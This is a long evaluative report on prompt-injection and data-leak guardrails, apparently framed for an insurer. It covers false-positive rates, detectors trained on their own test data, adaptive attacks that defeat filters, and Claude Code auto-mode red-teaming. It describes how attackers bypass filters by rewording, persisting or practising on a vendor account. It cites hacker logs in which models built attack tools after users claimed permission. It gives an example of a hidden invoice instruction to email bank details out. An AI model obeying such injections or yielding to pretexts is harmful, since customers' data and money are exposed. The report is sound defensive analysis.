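Extra training reduced false alarms only on prompts like those added. After the researchers trained DeBERTa on 419 more harmless prompts, the share it wrongly flagged fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The same could happen with update processes like NeuralTrust's, in which the vendor generates new training examples from past mistakes. If the vendor tests the fix on more generated examples, the problem may seem solved while customers' legitimate requests are still blocked.

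The 1,472 prompts are a stress test, so the 31% figure is not a forecast for ordinary customers. Few people ask an insurer about system prompts, though a company that sells cyber insurance might get such questions more often, for example when a client asks whether a policy covers an attack on the client's chatbot.

Specialist language can also cause false alarms and missed attacks. The word-based model flagged 25% of harmless legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights but no harmless medical texts. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 44% of attacks phrased in programming terms.

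### A password confirmation scored as an attack

An AI agent also reads the text its tools return, such as a record, a list or a confirmation, so a filter against indirect prompt injection has to inspect that text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how often fifteen detectors raise false alarms on it.

Liu used two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and τ-bench. In AgentDojo, an agent handles email, travel bookings, banking and office chat. In τ-bench, which is closer to an insurer's assistant, the agent serves customers of a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attacks and recorded what the tools returned, so every output was certain to be harmless. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

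The table shows seven of the detectors at their default thresholds. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs, because the agent then lacks something it needs or has to wait for a person.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
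| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

PIGuard flagged a short output confirming that a password had been updated and gave it the highest possible score, 1.00.

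A moderate error rate per output can stop a large share of tasks, because a task has several outputs and a single flag stops it. AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs. If a detector flags 30% of outputs at random, all 3.5 get through only 29% of the time (0.7^3.5), so it stops about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured for ProtectAI's detector. On the same assumption, a 1% false positive rate would stop almost one in ten ten-output tasks.

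Someone who tested ProtectAI's detector on ordinary text would not have expected this. The next table combines results from Liu and *PIDS-Bench* for this detector at the same default threshold.

| Harmless text | Share flagged by ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% |
| Business emails | 1.2% |
| Public prompts about security and AI | 8.3% |
| Introductory files of software projects | 9.8% |
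| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% |
| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 41.0% |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% |

The detector flagged more than 100 times as much of the text in the last row as in the first. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.5% for it, even though it could stop four out of five of a customer's tasks.

False positive rates roughly carry over from one set of tool outputs to another. Liu ranked the detectors by false positive rate on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of detectors and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Prismor is a clear exception, with a rate seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo.

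### Good scores on familiar tests

Detection carries over less well to new data. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the maker of Firefox, published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which compared open-source detectors on emails and tables from BIPIA, a set of indirect prompt injections. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that it was a strong guardrail and also "permissive enough to allow benign prompts through".

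Mozilla.ai reported PIGuard's precision but not its false positive rate, though readers can calculate it from the other figures. PIGuard caught about 10,800 of the 11,250 attacks in the email test. With a precision of 0.79, it must also have flagged about 2,870 of the 11,248 harmless prompts, or 26%. The table test used the same harmless prompts and twice as many attacks. Precision rose to 0.88 because attacks made up a larger share of the prompts, but the false positive rate was still about 26%, so a customer would have about as many legitimate requests blocked.

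The harmless prompts were also ordinary chatbot requests, while the attacks were embedded in emails and tables. A detector could do well on this test partly by telling emails from chatbot requests, but a customer needs it to tell emails that contain attacks from emails that don't.

Liu made that comparison using the same emails, tables or tool outputs without an injection (harmless) and with one (attacked). Each figure below is the recall at the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on that test.

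| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard is the best on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Kendall's tau between those two rankings is 0.01, so using BIPIA to choose a detector for AgentDojo's tasks would be about as good as choosing at random. Tau between the two agent benchmarks is 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only fifteen detectors.

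PIGuard's training data may explain this. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in the data its developers published, including 65 of the 75 text attacks from the half of BIPIA meant for training. The data contained none of the attacks from the other half, which is reserved for testing. The 95.1% was measured on that second half, so PIGuard had not been trained on those attacks, but it had been trained on emails and tables of the same kind, with attacks by the same writers inserted in the same places.

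A second check separates the effect of an attack's wording from that of the surrounding text. Liu planted instructions from InjecAgent, another public collection, in τ-bench product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 instructions, but only as short prompts, and this gave it no advantage when the instructions appeared in an unfamiliar kind of text. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't.

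By contrast, Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no text from any of the benchmarks in its published training sources. Those sources do contain documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on text with the same form as its training data. The evidence is consistent with this, but only these two detectors have enough published data to check, and Liu's search could detect only exact copies, not paraphrases.

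Every detector except PIGuard missed most of the BIPIA injections that, like Microsoft's example of a hidden request for a blog post, ask for something harmless and unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA texts, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a similar weakness in ten models that screen for harmful content, tested on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories of attack. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but all ten models did substantially worse on new attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks. The new attacks may have been harder, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models had trained on the public prompts.

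### No hard cases caught

LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, caught 60% of the attacks in Palit and Woods's test. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, researchers at the University of Nottingham tested LLM Guard's injection scanner on 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, which allows three false alarms among the harmless prompts, the scanner caught none of the attacks. At 5%, it caught one.

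On a larger set of 3,986 prompts without such deliberate lookalikes, the same LLM Guard scanner did better than the Nottingham models, but it still caught only 33% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate prompts.

A simple word-counting model showed the reverse pattern. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 23% of the attacks in the hard set and only 4% in the larger set. The hard attacks apparently use distinctive words that the model had learned from fewer than 700 training prompts.

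The Nottingham researchers suspect that poor calibration explains much of the weakness at low false positive rates. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are attacks. But recalibrating usually stretches or squeezes the scores without changing their order, and recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order. A recall of zero means several harmless prompts scored at least as high as the highest-scoring attack, and stretching the scale can't change that. In *PIDS-Bench*, recalibration roughly halved the error in DeBERTa's probabilities, but the detector still flagged exactly the same share of harmless prompts.

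LLM Guard's scanner runs ProtectAI v2, the detector that stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, so some of the poor results in these papers come from testing the same weak model. Newer detectors did much better in Liu's tests, which suggests that buyers can avoid the worst of the problem by choosing a detector carefully.

### From open models to commercial services

None of the five studies behind these results tested a commercial service. PIDS-Bench covers three models its researchers trained and four that anyone can download, two of them from Meta. Liu tested detectors that are free to download, though some require users to accept a licence first. The Nottingham researchers tested their own models and LLM Guard, while Young and Mozilla.ai tested only publicly available models. By contrast, all four filters in Sendín's comparison are commercial services.

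The calculation for rare attacks applies to both open models and commercial services, because the only detector measurements it uses are recall and false positive rate. But these researchers' rates don't carry over to commercial services. A vendor may have far more training data, combine several detectors or learn from live traffic, and nobody has published results for Cisco or AWS on AgentDojo's tool outputs.

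The general pattern probably applies to commercial filters too, since most of them also rely on trained classifiers and the outside comparisons found similar failures. For example, code review triggered false alarms in Unit 42's test, Lakera Guard wrongly flagged disguised harmless requests, and results differed between the two attack tools in the Edinburgh test.

Training overlap is harder to judge, because outsiders can't repeat Liu's search on a commercial filter unless the vendor opens its training data. Unit 42 took its jailbreaks from a public collection, and Li and colleagues took their prompts from eight public datasets, all of which a vendor could have used for training. Vendors are much less likely to have trained on Sendín's unpublished Dutch prompts.

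### What a customer can tune

Vendors can reply that the 8.9% false positive rate Sendín reports applies to one setting and that customers can choose another. Cisco publishes curves showing how its filter can perform at other thresholds, so it could fairly object to anyone who treats that rate as fixed.

How much recall a detector loses when its threshold is raised to reduce false positives depends on how well it ranks attacks above harmless text. Gate, the detector that Goehausen and Sousa evaluated, lost only 3.5 points of recall when they cut its false positive rate from 4.2% to 1%. On AgentDojo, PIGuard caught about 74% of the attacked outputs at its default threshold and flagged 20% of the harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the attacked outputs. An insurer that saw only the default figures couldn't tell how much recall its own filter would lose.

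A curve measured on one kind of text is also a poor guide to performance on another. From PIGuard's curve on BIPIA, the insurer would expect a recall of 95% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cisco's curves have the same limit because they describe performance on Cisco's own test prompts. The insurer needs one curve for its customers' messages and another for its tools' outputs. It may also need a different threshold for each, which Azure Prompt Shields doesn't allow.

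Liu acknowledges that the recall figures also overstate the detectors' performance, because each 1% threshold was set on the same harmless texts used for scoring.

Changing what the filter receives can work better than changing the threshold. AgentDojo's tools label each item in their output, for example with the word "message". When Liu removed these labels, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its recall hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a tag describing a text's source. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs with the general tag, but only 4.4% with the tag for tool output. Neither change made a weak detector good at strict settings. With the labels removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

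The insurer can measure its false positive rate without writing any attacks. It can replay a few thousand past requests and tool outputs through the filter in logging mode, have staff check whatever is flagged, and count the tasks the filter would have stopped. Recall is harder to measure because the insurer has to find or write attacks that look like the ones it will face.

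## Attackers who adapt to the filter

A static test uses attacks chosen in advance, so its score measures how well the filter recognises attacks people have already thought of. The score will still be accurate next year only if attackers keep writing as they do now, and an attacker whose message has been blocked has good reason to write the next one differently.

In an adaptive test, a person or program makes those revisions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The same year, researchers at Lancaster University and Mindgard reported getting altered attacks past several guardrails, including one of Microsoft's.

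### What the attacker can see

How quickly an attacker improves depends partly on what each attempt reveals. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final output, such as an answer or a filter's yes or no. A "no" looks the same whether the attempt nearly worked or was hopeless. At the next level, the attacker also sees scores, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.70 shows that a revision is working even if the filter still blocks it. With full access, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate which changes to the text would lower the score.

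Anyone who downloads an open detector such as PIGuard has full access to it. Commercial filters reveal less, sometimes only a yes or no. A fraudster who writes to the insurer's assistant may not even be able to tell whether the filter blocked his message or the model declined it. But he could open his own account with the filter's vendor and practise there, where the insurer wouldn't see his failed attempts. The insurer therefore shouldn't rely on attackers knowing little about its filter.

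Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, regardless of cost. Their results are more practical than Vassilev's proof, which gives no method for finding a successful prompt, but the insurer can't use them to work out whether an attack would cost a fraudster more than he could steal.

### The same defences under both kinds of test

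*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran static and adaptive attacks against the same seven defences. The tests used AgentDojo, the simulated workplace from Liu's study, with agents built on two small open language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Two of the seven defences, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are filters. Of the others, Spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted, and Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. DataSentinel and MELON check for signs that an injection has changed the model's behaviour, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in data.

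The static test used five sets of ready-made injections on 420 cases. The adaptive test used six programs that rewrote their injections after observing what the agent did. The most successful program had up to 200 tries at each case. For each defence, He and colleagues took the highest success rate of any attack. On Qwen3-4B, the mean of these rates rose from 21.7% in the static test to 41.8% in the adaptive test. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

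These averages don't isolate the effect of adapting, because the two tests used different cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases per model. They chose cases in which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended agent. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against the undefended agent also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, even though it had no defence for the attacker to adapt to.

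Comparing each defence with the undefended agent on the same cases is fairer. The table does this using the average success rate over all the attacks in each test.

| | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
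| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard stopped nine in ten of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it gave no measurable protection against the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often with PIGuard than with no defence, though with 40 cases per attack that may be chance. PromptGuard did little better. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 23 of the 40 cases with no defence, 23 with PromptGuard and 20 with PIGuard.

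The static test would also have misled a buyer choosing between defences. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard let through a fifth as many static attacks as Sandwiching, but twice as many adaptive ones. Sandwiching isn't a safe choice either, since it is one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed.

He and colleagues think the filters fail because they check text for similarity to known injections, and an attacker can reword an injection without changing its goal. This fits Liu's finding that detectors work best on text similar to their training data.

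The filters also reduced how often the agent finished the user's own task, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Under static attack, the undefended agent on Qwen3-4B finished the task in 44.5% of cases, compared with 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with PromptGuard. For the insurer, a customer whose invoice contained a hidden instruction could be safe from the fraud but not get her claim processed.

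These figures may not apply directly to commercial products. Both filters are free detectors, and both language models are much smaller than those most companies would use. PIGuard may also have run at a lenient setting, and a stricter one might have resisted the attacks for longer. In Liu's study, PIGuard's false alarms stopped more than half of the AgentDojo tasks, but in this test the agent completed as many clean tasks with PIGuard as without it.

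He and colleagues are also promoting a defence of their own, a model trained to check whether each action follows from the user's request. It kept the average success rate of adaptive attacks below 4% on both models. An insurer that rents its model can't retrain it this way. The 12 defences in the earlier study also show that developers' own results often don't hold up against later attackers.

### Forty-two attempts for an even chance

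A filter that blocks almost everything can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter has a 98.36% chance of blocking each new attempt, the block rate in F5's commissioned test, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.9836ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
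|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 42 | 50% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 200 | 96% |

The attacker has an even chance of getting past the filter within 42 attempts. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 attempts, a filter would have to block about 99.97% of them.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true chance can be higher or lower than the formula gives. It is lower if the attempts are too similar. In the extreme case where the filter always blocks most kinds of attack and always misses a few rare kinds, someone who sends 42 variations of one blocked attack will fail every time. The insurer can also lower the chance by suspending an account after five blocked messages, which limits the attacker to a 7.9% chance per account. Suspension works less well against instructions hidden in documents, which could arrive through many customers.

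An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to get past the filter. For example, if the first attempt has a 1.64% chance of passing and the chance rises by one percentage point with each further attempt, the attacker needs 11 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once. Someone who has already found a working attack on a copy of the filter may need just one.

A Cisco study suggests that assuming each prompt succeeds or fails independently can either overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. According to the trade publication SC Media, Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts and with 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts. Attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time in conversations, depending on the model. The two rates differed by more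 than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models.

The conversations averaged 4.8 prompts each, so some of the increase could come from having more tries. The third column below shows the success rate we would expect from 4.8 independent attempts at the single-prompt rate, assuming Cisco counted at most one success per conversation.

| Model | Single prompt | Expected from 4.8 independent attempts | Conversation |
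|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 62% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) | 34.1% | 86% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99% | 30.9% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok, extra tries alone would produce roughly the rate Cisco found. GPT-5.4 did about twice as badly as extra tries alone would explain, so the build-up of a conversation probably made it easier to manipulate. Nova Micro did much better in conversations than the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because the conversations used different prompts from the single-prompt tests.

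Cisco's study tested models, not filters. Cisco concludes that no model is safe against a persistent attacker, so companies need guardrails and other protection outside the model. Cisco sells such guardrails, and the study didn't test whether they would do better. Filters that ignore earlier turns, such as Google's Model Armor, could have the same weakness.

### No successes in 72 scenarios

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, and other checks look for hidden instructions in the text that tools return. These checks act as a guardrail, although they come from Anthropic, which also makes the model.

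Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the agent with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which the lab did not share with Anthropic. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode.

A score of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each scenario had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of no successes in 72 would be (1 − p)⁷². The highest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

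(1 − p)⁷² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 4.1%

Using all 720 attempts would give a bound of 0.4%, but those attempts are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If the agent resists a scenario once, it will probably resist it again, so 72 is the safer sample size.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the comparison, but nobody had revised them to get past auto mode.

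Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher named Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warns that these samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they are large enough to show that his attacks differ from the ones in the commissioned test. An attack with only a 4% chance of success would succeed in three or more of five runs less than one time in a thousand.

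The commissioned test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. With the mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is more informative about the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of the review, which could change the result.

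In a separate pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and told Anthropic which attacks had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This supports the vendors' claim that fast updates help, even against attacks the developer hasn't seen. It doesn't show how the new version would fare once attackers had time to study it. Testing that would require another round of attacks written against that version. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

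VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that, in results Anthropic published, an attacker that adapts succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments before safeguards were applied. VentureBeat warns against comparing this figure with another published score, 0.963, because that score measures robustness to known attacks. A buyer who saw only the numbers could easily conclude that the developer who ran the harder test had the worse product.

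Thousands of failed attacks still leave the same question open. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that resisted 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. If those were independent attempts of one kind, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. Willison accepts that developers' training has made injection much harder, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

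### What hackers' prompt logs show

Guardrail vendors can fairly object that most real attackers aren't professional researchers and won't run hundreds of automated revisions. The best recent evidence for this comes from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, which collected the prompt logs that AI coding tools left on the computers of people who used them for hacking and other abuse. Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* reports that these people used no sophisticated encoding or tricks. Most simply claimed to have permission for what they asked, and the model complied.

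The attackers' skill made a large difference to what they achieved. Novices built working tools that had few functions and were hard to improve, while experts built highly effective hacking systems. One French-speaking hacker, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate developer, scanned 9,180 computers on the internet and collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

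The logs support F5's view that much misuse is unoriginal, but they are weaker evidence that simple filters are enough. The people in the logs used simple methods because those worked. If a filter had blocked them, some would have given up and others would have tried something else, but the logs can't show how many would have done each. Talos found the logs because their owners had made mistakes, so careful attackers are probably under-represented.

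Several people in the logs did adapt, though without much skill. One was building a tool to overload websites with traffic. When the model began to object, he kept repeating that the machines were his own. The model kept objecting, but it had already built the basic tool. Another person wanted to send bulk email to addresses of doubtful origin. The model called his plan "phishing-adjacent", but withdrew its objection after he claimed that the addresses came from his own former users. A test with a fixed list of prompts would have missed him, because he got past the objection simply by persisting with a better story.

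Axios quotes Talos's Biasini as advising companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." He means the limits built into models, which the people in the logs encountered, not the separate filters that Cisco and others sell. Those people were also using general AI tools to attack others, not trying to trick a company's assistant. One of them got around a refusal by switching to a model without restrictions, which a fraudster can't do with the insurer's assistant.

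Attackers may soon need even less skill to adapt, because software can do it for them. The strongest attack in the tests by He and colleagues used a free language model with only four billion parameters to rewrite its injections, and a novice can run such a program once someone has packaged it. The insurer could also easily test how far persistence gets people without expertise by giving a few employees an hour each with a test copy of its assistant, letting them rephrase whatever the filter blocks, and recording how many attempts they need to get something through.

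## Tests of protection against data leakage

Vendors say that most guardrail products stop data leakage, but independent testers have examined that claim much less than they have examined protection against prompt injection.

### Three routes out of the assistant

An employee can paste confidential data into a prompt, as the claims handler did when she wanted a summary of a medical letter. The letter leaves the insurer as soon as she presses "send", so only a filter on the prompt can stop it. If she uses a public chatbot in her browser, a filter on the insurer's own assistant never receives the letter.

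The model can also reveal data from its instructions or from documents the application retrieved. Suppose a customer asks about her claim, the application fetches the wrong file, and the answer contains a stranger's diagnosis. Nothing in her question is suspicious, so a filter has to catch the leak in the answer. A filter that detects a diagnosis still can't identify whose it is, so access rules outside the filter have to handle that. If someone asks for the assistant's hidden instructions, a filter on prompts may also detect the request.

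Finally, an injected instruction can make an agent leak data. The vet's invoice might contain a hidden instruction to email the customer's bank details to an outside address. A filter on incoming documents could catch the instruction, and a check on tool calls could catch the email. A filter on answers would probably miss the leak, because the reply to the customer might only thank her for the invoice.

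### What the detectors look for

Pattern matching finds data with a fixed format, and some filters also check the digits against the Luhn rule, which payment card numbers follow. Starting from the right, you double every second digit, subtract nine from any result above nine, and add up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. About one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes, so a filter that relied on this rule alone would mistake roughly a tenth of an insurer's sixteen-digit claim numbers for payment cards.

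US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so a detector often looks for a label such as "SSN" nearby.

Names have no fixed format, so filters find them with a model trained on labelled examples. The model identifies likely names and places partly from the surrounding words. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, combines this technique with pattern matching. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes how Presidio scores each match and ignores those below a threshold. A pattern match scores 1.0 if a checksum confirms it and 0.85 otherwise, while the score for a name comes from the trained model. These scores aren't probabilities, so a threshold of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the matches are correct.

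Each technique makes different mistakes. *PIIBench* (2026) reports that rules alone miss job titles, usernames and names in running text. *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), which promotes a competing detector, reports that Presidio mistook "Black Friday" for a sensitive date and that Amazon Comprehend, AWS's text analysis service, missed email addresses inside web links.

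Output scanning applies the same detectors to the model's finished answer. It can also search the answer for text the owner knows in advance, such as the assistant's instructions. An exact search fails if the model summarises or translates that text.

None of these methods can reliably catch a secret expressed in ordinary words. "The mayor's wife has withdrawn her claim for fertility treatment" contains no name, number or date, but many people in the town would know who she is. "We settle injury claims for up to twice our first offer" is a trade secret with no recognisable format. A second language model acting as a judge could catch the trade secret if its instructions listed settlement limits as confidential, but the insurer would have to list every such subject beforehand.

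Detectors also flag harmless data because they mostly ignore context. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) points out that Presidio and Google's detector treat any match to a known pattern as sensitive. A filter like that could remove a vet's phone number from an answer to a customer who asked for it.

### Scores on personal data

The most useful independent comparison of commercial detectors is in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages from the files of American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach wanted to remove personal data before releasing a corrected version, so they tested four detectors on 1,773 documents in which people had already marked the personal data by hand.

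The table shows how often each detector found each type of data, as a share of the documents containing that type. A dash means the detector doesn't support the type. "Google" is the service now called Sensitive Data Protection, which researchers still call DLP.

| Type of data | Presidio | Google | Azure | Amazon Comprehend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 97% | 93% | 70% | 77% |
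| Age | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Date of birth | – | 82% | – | – |
| Sex or gender | – | 100% | – | – |
| Health, religion, nationality, marital status, place of birth, home address, home telephone | – | – | – | – |

The free tool found more Social Security numbers than any of the three paid services. The detectors missed numbers whose label was far above them in a column heading, and numbers with no label, such as one in brackets after a person's name. None of the four detectors supports health details (last row), which matters more to an insurer because these are among the most sensitive data it holds. The dashes for home addresses and telephone numbers are less serious, because the services detect addresses and telephone numbers but can't distinguish a person's home from an office.

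Larson and Leach report only recall, so Presidio's 97% may have come with many false alarms. The pages are also old scans, and errors in reading them may have hidden some numbers. Customers' typed messages would be cleaner, though scanned invoices might not be.

Azure did better in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026), where its filter caught 86.5% of 215 short samples with personal data and flagged none of the 185 samples without any. With so few clean samples, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.6%. The test is also less independent, because Kumar's company, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway through which customers can use Azure's filter. The samples were handmade, and one counted as caught if the filter reacted to it at all, so a message with a name, an address and a card number would count even if the filter removed only the card number.

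Neither test provides much evidence about other languages. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a set of artificial records in 25 languages, including Dutch, with 51 types of personal data. They tested five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 in each language. They work at the software company ServiceNow, which made none of the detectors. The last column gives recall on the most sensitive types, which include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

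| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER (open model) | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (open model) | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

Presidio, the best of the four on Social Security numbers, found only 7% of the sensitive data here. Part of the difference may be due to language, since Presidio supports only English by default. But its patterns also weren't designed to recognise a sentence about someone's illness. It found 2% of partial identifiers, such as the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude 84%.

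Vats and colleagues suspect that artificial text states things like religion more plainly than real text does, which would inflate the general language models' scores. Larson and Leach cite a study in which several language models did worse than simple patterns on Social Security numbers. An insurer might do best with patterns for numbers and a language model for everything else, if it can accept the extra delay and cost.

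None of these tests covers the sensitive information filters in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Amazon Comprehend is a separate AWS product, so its 77% result doesn't apply to them. *SurrogateShield* (2026) explains that it used Presidio as its baseline partly because commercial services don't fully disclose how they detect data, which makes a controlled comparison hard to reproduce. Larson and Leach measured three such services despite this difficulty.

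False alarms are another gap. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless traffic. It therefore compares detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1% on real chatbot conversations. Anyone with accounts at AWS, Microsoft and Google could test those companies' filters the same way.

### Ten identifiers in one record

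*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes 95% recall as a practical benchmark for software that removes names and numbers from medical notes. That figure applies to one identifier at a time, so software that meets it can still miss some of the many identifiers in a customer's file.

Suppose each identifier has a chance r of being caught, and the errors are independent. The chance that a filter catches all n identifiers in a record is rⁿ. For ten identifiers at 95% recall, this is:

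0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

The filter would therefore leave something exposed in four records out of ten.

| Recall per identifier | All 5 caught | All 10 caught | All 24 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 8% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 89% |

To clean 95% of ten-identifier records completely, the filter needs a recall of about 99.5% per identifier.

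Real errors aren't independent, and the share of clean records depends on how they cluster. A filter with 95% recall, run on 1,000 records with ten identifiers each, misses 500 of the 10,000 identifiers. If the misses all fall in the same 50 records, perhaps because those were badly scanned, the other 950 are clean. If they fall in 500 different records, only half are clean. The 60% expected from independent errors lies between these extremes, and recall alone can't show where a particular filter falls.

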